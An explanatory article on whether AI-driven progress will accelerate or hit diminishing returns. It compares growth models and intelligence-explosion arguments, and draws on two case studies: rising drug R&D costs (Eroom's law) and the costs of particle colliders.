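# Is AI-driven progress bounded by diminishing returns? Rising research costs and the shape of technological growth

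## What distinguishes exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth?

Research has diminishing returns when each further unit of research effort yields less progress than the one before. Many fields show this pattern. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chip makers have kept up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing speeds, only by adding more and more labour and capital. It is unclear whether artificial intelligence will follow the same pattern, because AI companies have begun to use AI for the research that produces better AI. Progress may slow down and level off if that research keeps getting harder, or speed up if AI systems supply research effort faster than the problems get harder.

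By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites that figure as one reason to expect AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR studied Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the acceleration coming from AI. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, agrees that AI helps improve AI but doubts that this feedback loop will run away. On his reading of the data, the loop would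 have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the case for a runaway process in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

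"Takeoff" now refers to the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Its speed is disputed. Naam describes a "fast takeoff" as a surge to superintelligence within a year, months or even days. A slow takeoff could take decades, or stall.

Good's premises don't determine the speed of improvement, because they don't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long it takes to build. Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also describes how one could fail. Suppose that an amount of cognitive work w improves a system only by log(w). The system reinvests that gain and gets log(w + log(w)), then reinvests again. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second 6.915, and the third the same as the second to three decimal places. The machine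 does improve itself, as Good said it would, but reinvesting adds almost nothing, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives a milder example. If the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows like T·log(T), barely faster than a straight line. Neither example proves that AI research has logarithmic returns, but both show that self-improvement does not "unquestionably" lead to an explosion. Depending on the returns, progress can also be slow or fizzle out.

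### One law and a ceiling

Let A stand for the level of technology, and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. Much of the literature on intelligence explosions starts from a single law:

dA/dt = k·A^p

The constant k scales the speed of growth, and the growth exponent p (which Ord writes as r) measures how strongly the current level of A feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(p−1), so the sign of p − 1 determines the kind of curve.

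At p = 1, the growth rate is the constant k, so A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k.

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. At p = ½, A grows with the square of time, and at p = 0 it grows linearly. In these cases A never stops growing, but any exponential eventually overtakes it.

When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level A. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the fitted curve goes to infinity at a finite date. A small increase dA takes a time of dA/(k·A^p). These times shrink so quickly as A rises that their sum from the starting level A₀ to infinity is finite and equals 1/((p−1)·k·A₀^(p−1)).

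Ord retells a 1985 example of hyperbolic growth from Ray Solomonoff, an early computer scientist, that needs no calculus. Suppose AI systems supply all the labour behind Moore's Law. Each doubling of computing speed then doubles the speed of the researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in four years. Ord does not offer this as a forecast. Each generation of chips needs more labour than the last, and factories take time to build.

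The logistic curve, or S-curve, is the p = 1 law with a ceiling K:

dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

While A is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As A nears K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where A is half of K and the curve stops steepening and starts to flatten. The percentage growth rate, however, falls from the start, long before a bend is visible in the curve.

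Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, growth accelerates forever, but the quantity never becomes infinite at any finite date. The law dA/dt = A·log(A) behaves similarly. Ray Kurzweil, whom most people associate with the "technological singularity", preferred this law to a hyperbola because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

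Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Modellers expect a hyperbola to fit part of the growth and then fail, much as an exponential describes the early growth of an animal population but fails when the food runs out. A hyperbola can still be the best model within the range where it holds.

### The same start, three endings

Suppose an exponential curve, a hyperbola with p = 2 and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 all start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year, compounded continuously.

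| Year | Logistic (K = 100) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbola (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.08 | 7.39 | – |
| 45 | 48.8 | 90.0 | – |
| 60 | 81.2 | 403 | – |

After three years the hyperbola is 6% above the other two curves, and in year 10 it goes to infinity. Measurements of technology are seldom accurate to within 6%, so a forecaster in year 3 could reasonably expect any of the three kinds of growth. A hyperbola with p closer to 1 is even harder to distinguish from an exponential than this one, where p = 2. With p = 1.1, it goes to infinity in year 100, and in year 3 it differs from the exponential by less than half a percent.

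The exponential and the logistic take much longer to separate. By year 20 both have risen about sevenfold and are only 4% apart. The logistic reaches its inflection point in year 45, when the exponential is almost twice as high. Early data also contain very little information about where the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000, with the same start, changes the logistic's value in year 20 from 7.08 to 7.36.

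Doubling times separate the curves somewhat better than levels do. On the exponential, every doubling takes 6.9 years. On the hyperbola, the first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, which is Solomonoff's series again. On the logistic, the first takes 7.0 years, the doubling from 25 to 50 takes 10.9, and the quantity never doubles again after that. But a trend in doubling times only shows up after several doublings, and by then a hyperbola is close to the date when it becomes infinite.

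Growth curves with the same shape can also differ greatly in speed. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, and the number of neutrons in the reactor doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky points out that this doubling time depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge with a delay. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had sustained the same multiplication factor alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would be exponential in both cases, but only the slower rate leaves time to insert a control rod.

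An argument against hyperbolic growth does not by itself show that an AI takeoff would be slow, because growth can be fast without being hyperbolic. The economist Robin Hanson, whose view Yudkowsky takes as his model of steady exponential growth, has predicted that the world economy will double every month to every year once machines do the thinking. Ord points out that if AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

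The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. Chess players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, one that tracks the odds of winning. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen roughly exponentially. Ord sees no obvious fact about which description is right. Because a logarithm turns any exponential into a straight line, "AI progress is exponential" means little without a stated scale. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove the defining features of the other two curves, since hyperbolic growth still goes to infinity at the same finite time and logistic growth still has a ceiling.

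### Rising costs, slowing progress and ceilings

People who argue about diminishing returns often slide between three claims:

- Each discovery costs more than the last.
- Progress slows unless research effort grows.
- Progress has a ceiling.

Rising costs per discovery are compatible with every curve in the table. If the budget grows as fast as the difficulty, growth stays exponential, and someone who looked only at the results could not tell that each discovery was costing more.

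Economists of innovation generally hold that research costs rise and that progress therefore slows unless effort grows. Charles Jones built both ideas into a growth model in 1995. Its research equation relates the speed of progress to research effort and existing technology. Ord explains that, under this equation, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth that economies did achieve to exponential population growth.

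Growth in such a model slows only in percentage terms. With p = ½ and the same start as before, the growth rate falls from 10% a year to 2.5% by year 60, when A reaches 16, but the yearly gain quadruples. The curve passes 100 in year 180 and keeps rising without limit. Both "steeply diminishing returns" and "unlimited progress" describe it correctly.

A ceiling therefore requires a further assumption, that there is some limit K that research cannot get past. Forecasters who fit S-curves believe that such a K exists and, usually, that they can estimate it roughly from the data so far. The worked example gives reason to doubt such estimates unless the inflection point is near or already past. In the standard economic models, rising costs alone do not produce a ceiling, although Ord adds that this results from the models' simple power-law form and that other equations easily produce one.

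Modellers of an intelligence explosion accept more of this than their critics tend to assume. The recent models that Ord surveys keep the rising difficulty in Jones's equation but change how research effort grows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued until AI matched the human total. If better AI means more research effort, effort rises with A, which raises the exponent p, perhaps past 1. They also accept that a feedback loop in software "has to plateau", but they place the limit very far above present systems.

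Naam doubts that a sudden explosion is coming because he thinks the feedback is too weak, not because he expects a low ceiling. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. He and the modellers disagree about how much additional progress a given increase in AI research effort produces.

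## Does a new drug cost more to discover than it used to?

Yes, a new drug cost about a hundred times as much to discover in 2010 as in 1950, after adjusting for inflation. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that a billion dollars of the industry's research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation, had yielded half as many new medicines every nine years or so, counting only those that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved. They named this trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it runs in the opposite direction to Moore's Law.

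Sixty years at that rate is between six and seven halvings, which gives the factor of a hundred. The cost of a new drug rose about 8% a year faster than inflation. But approvals stayed between 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, according to Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. The stock of medicines therefore grew roughly in a straight line while R&D spending grew exponentially.

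Approvals per dollar is a crude measure. It counts a drug that adds a few weeks of life the same as a COVID vaccine, and an approval today the same as one from the 1960s. Healthy years of life gained would be a better measure, but Scannell doubts that anyone can calculate it very precisely. Still, the average drug would have to be about a hundred times more valuable than in 1950 to offset the rise in cost, and he says most new drugs offer only marginal gains. He also finds declines on several other measures and cites similar results, including the economy-wide study by Bloom and colleagues, which covers health research.

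The decline is especially odd because the tools of drug research improved so much. Scannell and Bosley (2016) list some of the gains in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster after the 1970s. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Yet drug candidates now fail in clinical trials more often than they did in the 1970s.

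### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Scannell went through again with Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*.

He calls the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls by about 90%, but it works as well as before. Doctors and insurers then have little reason to pay for a new drug unless it is clearly better. These cheap generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Drug companies therefore leave the diseases that already have good treatments and move to those where research has had less success, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

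Another cause is the "cautious regulator". The United States tightened its drug law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators reflect what society expects. Doctors in the 1950s treated many patients as experimental material, which may have been very productive, but few people would want to go back to it.

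Drug companies also tended to "throw money at" problems by adding staff and increasing budgets. They could afford to because drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, and a large budget also brought status. This extra spending raises the cost per drug even if discoveries are no harder to make.

The last cause in the paper is the "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would improve a molecule's chances of working in people. They bought tools that made the early steps far more efficient, but those steps did not limit the number of successful drugs.

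Scannell and Bosley criticise the common explanation that the industry has picked the low-hanging fruit. People who offer it rarely specify what the fruit is, and they may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. The explanation also risks being circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become less efficient. Chemists still have plenty of molecules to make, and Scannell thinks many biological targets remain unexploited. A new blood-pressure drug may be no harder to find than it was in 1970, but it is worth much less now that cheap ones exist.

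Part of the rise in drug costs comes from harder problems, which resembles the diminishing returns in economists' growth models. The rest comes from competition with old drugs, stricter safety standards and loose budgets. A chart of drugs per billion dollars can't separate these causes, so anyone using drugs as a precedent for AI would be wrong to read the whole hundredfold decline as a measure of how fast ideas get harder to find.

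### Why better screening did not help

A drug company can't test millions of molecules on patients, so it tests them on substitutes, such as proteins in a dish, cell cultures and mice, and sends the most promising ones to human trials. Scannell and Bosley define the predictive validity of such a substitute, or "model", as how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking they would get in a more definitive later test, ideally in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

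They then built a mathematical model of the search for drugs. Each candidate has a laboratory score and a patient score, which both follow a bell curve and have a given correlation. The company keeps the candidates whose laboratory score is above a threshold, and mass screening lets it set that threshold very high.

This helps less than one might expect, because by a rough calculation, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between laboratory and patient scores can cancel a hundredfold increase in screening. At a correlation of 0.5, a compound that just makes the top one in 10,000 scores about 3.7 standard deviations above average in the laboratory, and its expected score in patients is half that, about 1.9. At a correlation of 0.4, a compound needs a laboratory score of about 4.8 to have the same expected score in patients, which means the company has to pick from the top one in a million.

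Across much of the range that Scannell and Bosley simulated, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and a drug's value in patients often mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds screened, and could offset even a hundredfold change. When the correlation was very low, extra screening did almost nothing. Using several weaker tests also worked less well than using one good one. In one set of simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one true success for every 14 candidates screened, while three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70.

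Few people in the industry would have noticed a difference of 0.1, and Scannell and Bosley think most would dismiss it as experimental noise. But a manager can easily count compounds and report a tenfold increase to the board.

They argue that the long decline happened because good models fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so they led to good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to use the models again. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers, for which the models are poor. Poor models can stay in use for decades because they never lead to a drug that makes them unnecessary.

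Older drug discovery methods could be slow and still work well. In the early 1970s, James Black's team tested compounds in live animals as part of developing drugs that reduce stomach acid. Each round of tests was expensive and covered very few compounds, but it measured a compound's strength, behaviour in the body and side effects together. Researchers who later began by looking for the compounds that bound most tightly to a target protein often ended up with ones that were poor in other respects.

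This account is persuasive but still a hypothesis. The simulations show that a modest fall in predictive validity would be enough to cancel large gains in screening, but not that validity actually fell. Nobody can measure validity precisely, because that would mean testing many candidates in several models and then in people, including those that looked useless.

The indirect evidence suggests that preclinical research is often a poor guide. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites an analysis by Prinz and colleagues of 57 drug discovery projects, more than two-thirds of which ended after major discrepancies with the published data. It also cites Begley and Ellis, who could confirm the main findings of only six of 53 landmark cancer studies. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, only about a third of highly cited animal studies led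 to randomised human trials. But these figures describe preclinical research at one time, so they don't show that it was more reliable in 1960, which must be true for the hypothesis to hold.

### The partial recovery since 2010

Eroom's law held for sixty years and stopped holding at about the time it was named. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) extended the data past 2010 and found a modest improvement. The Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, funded that study. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) summarise the finding on *Journal Club*, a venture capital firm's podcast, as showing that costs have stabilised. Pammolli (2020) also saw signs of a turn, including a regular increase in yearly approvals.

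Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's blog post, claims that the cost of a new drug is still rising exponentially and credits Scannell with showing this. But Scannell himself told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010, and his description deserves more weight. A flat rate is still an improvement on the old trend, which would have made a new drug about three times as expensive in 2025 as in 2010.

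The number of drugs approved each year roughly doubled after 2010 but has not kept climbing. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 novel drugs that its main drug centre approved in 2025. Yearly approvals since 2016 have ranged from 22 to 59, averaging about 46 over the first five years and 47 over the last five. With the average this steady, the cost per drug now depends almost entirely on how fast spending grows.

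The newer drugs also tend to treat fewer people. Half of the 2025 approvals were designated as treatments for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. Ringel and colleagues had already found that the number of eligible patients per new drug was falling. So the research cost per drug could stay flat while the cost per eligible patient rises.

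Scannell thinks predictive validity explains the recovery as well as the decline. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can identify the patients who share it and build a laboratory model around the same fault. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, where single genes matter less. If he is right, the recovery came from a group of diseases that are easy to model, and it should weaken once companies have worked through them.

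In the early 1960s the drug industry's net income was about twice its R&D spending, but R&D spending now exceeds net income. For decades, growing profits paid for the rising cost of research, until costs outgrew them and returns began to fall around 2000. Scannell told Lubroth that recent returns were probably below the cost of capital, although the new weight-loss and diabetes drugs may have raised them a little. An industry can offset rising difficulty with exponentially rising budgets only as long as someone will fund them.

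### How to price one approved drug

Cost estimates for "a new drug" differ partly because they measure different things. *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (Riccaboni, 2012) distinguishes total R&D spending from spending on specific projects, and also tracks the "capitalised" cost of a drug. Eroom's law uses total spending, which includes every failure, while an estimate built up from individual projects has to add the cost of failures.

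To do this, an analyst works out how many candidates must enter each stage for one to reach the market, multiplies that number by the cost per candidate at that stage, and adds up the stages. The total depends heavily on the failure rate. *Unlocking the feasibility of rare disease drug development*, from BridgeBio, a company in that field, assumes success rates of about 40% to 80% per stage, from preclinical work through three phases of human trials. If each of the four stages had an 80% success rate, a company would need to start 2.4 candidates for each success. At 60% it would need 7.7, and at 40% it would need 39.

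A capitalised estimate then adds the return investors could have earned elsewhere, by compounding each expense up to the date of approval. At 10% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million, while the same sum spent two years before counts as $121 million. A large part of a headline figure can therefore be forgone returns rather than money spent on research. Capitalising also gives more weight to spending on early research, which affects the estimated value of AI.

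### What AI could change

Most of the obvious uses of AI in drug research come before human trials. AI can predict protein structures, propose molecules and choose which ones to make next. In the trials that follow, Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it in a larger group of patients.

If AI made everything before human trials free, a drug company would save all of its preclinical spending, including what it spent on failures. If preclinical work instead cost the same as before but Phase II succeeded twice as often, the company would need half as many candidates in Phase II and every earlier stage to send the same number on to Phase III. It would save half of its preclinical, Phase I and Phase II spending. Phase III would cost the same, provided that its success rate did not change.

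Making preclinical work free therefore saves more only if that work costs more than Phases I and II combined. The table uses made-up cost shares to show that either result is possible.

| Preclinical share of cost | Phases I and II | Phase III and approval | Saving if preclinical work is free | Saving if Phase II success doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 35% | 20% | 32.5% |
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
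| 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 37.5% |

Capitalising costs raises the preclinical share, so the same project can fall in the first row under one accounting method and in the last row under the other. Preclinical savings can therefore matter even if trials are the expensive part.

But both savings are far too small to reverse a hundredfold rise. If free preclinical work cut the cost of a drug by a third, and costs then grew at the old rate of 8% a year, the cost would return to its earlier level in a little over five years. The saving also couldn't be repeated, because preclinical work can't cost less than zero. To keep lowering the cost of drugs, AI would have to keep getting better at choosing which candidates go into trials.

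Scannell expected AI to have a modest near-term effect on the industry's productivity because the data on poorly treated diseases come from the same weak disease models that have failed to yield drugs for them. An AI system trained on such data will learn their errors. His view was more mixed in the later interview with Lubroth, which also covers AI agents and large biological models. He calls many of the new tools incredibly useful but still warns that feeding AI data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

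Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start from human data or realistic biology and then use AI to screen more possibilities. By his mathematics, this should work very well, because extra screening helps most when predictive validity is already high. He is not neutral, since he runs a biotech company and advises some of the firms he praises.

Trial success rates are the natural test of AI-designed drugs, but a high pass rate in one phase can be misleading. In 2025, Scannell and John Mellnik split the pass rate into good drugs that rightly pass and bad drugs that wrongly pass. Suppose 20% of candidates are good, and a Phase II trial passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The pass rate is 32%, and half of the drugs that pass are good. If a more lenient trial passes half of the bad ones, the pass rate rises to 56%, but only 29% of the drugs that pass are good. The extra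 bad drugs then fail in Phase III, where failure costs more. Phase I trials mainly test safety, and a safe drug can be ineffective, so their results are even weaker evidence of whether AI picks effective drugs.

Even with better predictions, drug companies would still have to wait for results in patients, and slow physical experiments may also limit the speed of an AI takeoff. Scannell compares drug companies' use of AI to the arrival of electric power in American factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, which improved productivity very little. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt the factories around small motors at each workstation. He suspects that many drug companies that call themselves "AI-native" have so far added AI without reorganizing their work around it.

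## Does each discovery in particle physics cost more than the last?

Each discovery in particle physics probably does cost more than the last, although this depends on what counts as a discovery. The machines at the frontier have become far larger and more expensive, while major discoveries have become rarer.

Particle physics is a simpler case than drug development because a discovery doesn't have to compete with cheap generics or win regulatory approval. Much of the cost goes into reaching higher collision energies, and physicists understand why that is expensive.

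Physicists measure collision energies in electronvolts (eV), usually in millions (MeV), billions (GeV) or trillions (TeV). A collision can create a particle only if it supplies at least the energy equivalent of the particle's mass, so heavier particles require higher-energy collisions.

### From the cyclotron to the Large Hadron Collider

Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, built at Berkeley around 1931, fit in one hand and accelerated particles to 80,000 eV. In a cyclotron, a magnet bends the particles into a spiral and an alternating voltage accelerates them on each turn. This method stops working as the particles approach the speed of light, because they fall out of step with the voltage. Berkeley's Bevatron (1954) was a synchrotron, which raises its magnetic field as the particles speed up to keep them on a fixed ring.

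The Bevatron fired its beam at a stationary target, which wastes energy because the debris keeps moving forward. Of the beam's 6.2 GeV, only about 3.9 GeV was available to make new particles. Later machines, called colliders, avoid this loss by firing two beams at each other. They include the Tevatron at Fermilab, near Chicago, and the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) and Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

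*A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (Shiltsev, 2014) converts the costs of 17 recent or planned machines to 2014 dollars. It leaves out older machines, partly because standard inflation indices don't convert their costs reliably, so the table gives no cost for them.

| Machine | Energy | Cost | Principal discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley 60-inch cyclotron (1939) | 16 MeV beam | – | Plutonium |
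| Bevatron (1954) | 3.9 GeV | – | Antiproton |
| Tevatron (1980s) | 1.96 TeV | – | Top quark |
| LEP (1989) | 0.209 TeV | – | Only three light kinds of neutrino exist |
| Superconducting Super Collider (never finished) | 40 TeV | $19–25 billion | None |
| LHC (2008) | 13.6 TeV | $7–11 billion | Higgs boson |
| Future Circular Collider, electron stage (proposed) | 0.365 TeV | 15 billion Swiss francs, not adjusted | – |
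| Future Circular Collider, proton stage (proposed) | 100 TeV | About $30 billion, from Shiltsev's model | – |

The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The LHC was cheaper partly because CERN put it in the 27 km tunnel it had begun digging for LEP in 1983.

### Why higher energy needs a larger ring

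The faster a charged particle moves, the harder it is to bend its path. For particles close to the speed of light, the energy in GeV is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in metres. The LHC was designed for 7,000 GeV per beam and a field of 8.3 tesla, which gives a radius of 2.8 km. To double the energy, engineers must double the field or the radius.

Colliders have reached higher energies both by getting longer and by using stronger magnets. According to a 1996 review, *Future Colliders*, the energy of proton and similar colliders had risen as their length to the power of 1.3, faster than in proportion, because magnets had become stronger. Raising the energy through magnets alone is hard. Shiltsev discusses a 33 TeV collider in the LHC's tunnel, which would need 20-tesla magnets.

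Another problem with electrons is that charged particles radiate energy when they go round a bend. The loss per turn is proportional to the fourth power of the particle's energy and inversely proportional to the radius of the bend. A proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so at the same energy and radius it loses only about one ten-trillionth as much. At LEP's top energy, electrons lost about 3% of their energy on every turn.

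A larger ring reduces this loss but needs a longer tunnel. Suppose the tunnel costs a·r and the equipment that replaces the lost energy costs b·E⁴/r, where r is the radius and E the energy. The total cost is lowest when r is proportional to E², so doubling the energy means quadrupling the radius. *Future Colliders* found roughly this relation among real electron machines. The relation also fits the electron stage of the Future Circular Collider (FCC), whose 91 km ring would be 3.4 times as long as LEP's and reach 1.75 times its energy.

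Physicists still build electron colliders because their collisions are cleaner than those in proton colliders. Protons are bundles of smaller particles, each with only part of the proton's energy, so comparing the two kinds of collider on energy alone is misleading.

### Cost per unit of energy and cost per discovery

Shiltsev fitted the total cost of a new accelerator with three terms:

Cost = α·√(L/10 km) + β·√(E/1 TeV) + γ·√(P/100 MW)

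L is the total tunnel length, E the collision energy and P the electric power the site needs. The coefficients α and γ are both $2 billion. β is a price for accelerator technology, which is $2 billion for superconducting magnets and $8–10 billion for the radio-frequency cavities that push particles forward in a linear collider. This β is different from the one in growth models, which measures how ideas get harder to find.

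For the Superconducting Super Collider, the three terms are $5.9 billion, $12.6 billion and $2 billion. Their sum, $20.5 billion, is within the range Shiltsev derived from the project's own estimates. The formula gives $12 billion for the LHC, which is more than CERN spent, as expected, since the formula assumes a new site with no existing tunnel. For a 100 TeV proton machine, it gives $30.3 billion, plus or minus $9 billion.

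The model matches the 17 costs to within about 30%. But Shiltsev chose square roots partly for simplicity, and his best fit for the power term was nearly linear. In *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators* (2019), he says the formula proved very useful for rough estimates in US and European planning. The *Report of the Snowmass 2021 Collider Implementation Task Force* (2022) found that an updated version agreed with a 30-parameter model to within about 35%, while another three-term formula gave costs about 45% higher. These comparisons are only between models, so they don't show that any of them predicts the final cost.

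Under Shiltsev's formula, if energy, tunnel length and power all rise tenfold, the total cost rises 3.2-fold, so the cost per TeV falls by about two-thirds. *Future Colliders* found that the cost of older machines rose as the 0.85th power of their length. Combined with the energy trend for proton colliders, this implies that a machine with ten times the energy costs about 4.5 times as much, so the cost per TeV falls by more than half.

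Actual costs per TeV have also fallen. Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, completed around 1999, cost $1.6–2.4 billion per TeV in 2014 dollars, while the LHC cost $0.5–0.8 billion per TeV. Both used superconducting magnets and existing tunnels. However, much of the fall probably comes from economies of scale, and physicists who need to reach the next energy level still have to pay for the whole machine.

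The formula's tunnel and magnet terms give a rough idea of the cost per discovery. They total $4.4 billion for a machine of the Tevatron's size and energy, $10.8 billion for the LHC and $26.3 billion for a 100 TeV collider in a 100 km tunnel. Per TeV, that is $2.2 billion, $0.8 billion and $0.26 billion. These figures compare the machines on the same basis, though they are not exactly what anyone paid. By this measure, the LHC, which found the Higgs boson, cost about two and a half times as much as the Tevatron, which found the top quark, but only about a third as much per TeV. Similarly, frontier AI models are getting more expensive while the price of a fixed capability is falling.

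### Will CERN build the next machine?

In May 2026 CERN's Council, which represents the member states, named the FCC's electron stage as the preferred next flagship collider. The vote was unanimous, according to the Council's president, Fountas (2026), in *Regrouping for success*. The collider has not yet been approved, but CERN (2026) expects the Council to be ready to decide by 2028. If the full machine proves infeasible, the strategy recommends a reduced version.

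According to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*, member states' contributions would cover half of the collider's cost of 15 billion francs. CERN hopes for €3 billion from the European Union, and private donors have pledged €860 million. That leaves about 4 billion francs to find. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to using the EU budget. China has put off a decision on its own 100 km collider until 2030.

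In late October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still visiting European capitals to seek support, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026). *Projet FCC du CERN* (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026) reports that a four-month public debate in France ended on 1 October. In Geneva, campaigners want a public vote on large CERN projects. Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* reports that opponents expect the cost to double.

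Even if the Council approves the collider, the LHC's energy record will stand for decades. Superinteressante's *Comitê oficializa planos de construir o maior acelerador de partículas do mundo* (2026) reports that the proton stage would replace the electron stage after about 2070. CERN would therefore take more than 60 years from the LHC's start to raise its collision energy sevenfold. Before that, the electron stage would measure the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely, which might reveal new physics indirectly.

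### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that all of natural science tends to follow this pattern. According to Cotton-Barratt's summary for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries accumulate at a steady rate while the resources behind them grow exponentially. He concluded that the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of the resources, so each further discovery multiplies the total resources required by a constant factor. The slow, steady growth in drug approvals before 2010 also fits this law.

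Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, attributes the rising cost to the limits of instruments. Scientists first explore conditions close to those of everyday life, then more extreme temperatures, pressures and energies. Each generation of equipment allows a certain set of major findings. After making those findings, scientists need equipment that is typically about ten times better, and it costs more. Rescher sees no absolute limit to discovery, but he expects its cost to keep rising.

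Under Shiltsev's formula for collider costs, if every major discovery needed a tenfold increase in energy, tunnel length and power, each would need a machine about 3.2 times as expensive as the last. The cost of equal steps in progress would then rise exponentially, as in Rescher's account, even though the price per TeV would fall at every step.

Actual discoveries have slowed since the early 1980s. Between 1974 and 1983, accelerator experiments found the charm and bottom quarks, the tau, the gluon, and the W and Z bosons. Since then, they have found the top quark in 1995, the tau neutrino in 2000 and the Higgs boson in 2012. Rescher's law predicts this slowdown if budgets stop growing exponentially, and Shiltsev assumed in 2014 that world spending on particle physics would stay near $3 billion a year. But these particles also complete the list in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of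 particle physics. Discoveries may have slowed because few particles on that list were left to find, and nobody knows whether a larger collider would find others.

Higher energy doesn't explain every discovery either. The Higgs boson is lighter than the top quark, and the Tevatron had enough energy to make it. The LHC found it by producing far more Higgs bosons, enough to stand out from other collisions. Shiltsev's formula leaves out the collision rate.

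The cost per discovery also depends heavily on what counts as a discovery. The LHC has found one new elementary particle and dozens of composite ones made of known quarks. Counting them all would cut its cost per discovery from billions of dollars to perhaps a few hundred million. LEP found no new elementary particle, but it showed that there are only three light kinds of neutrino, which many physicists would call a first-rate result. The two colliders also used the same tunnel, and there is no obvious way to divide its cost between them.

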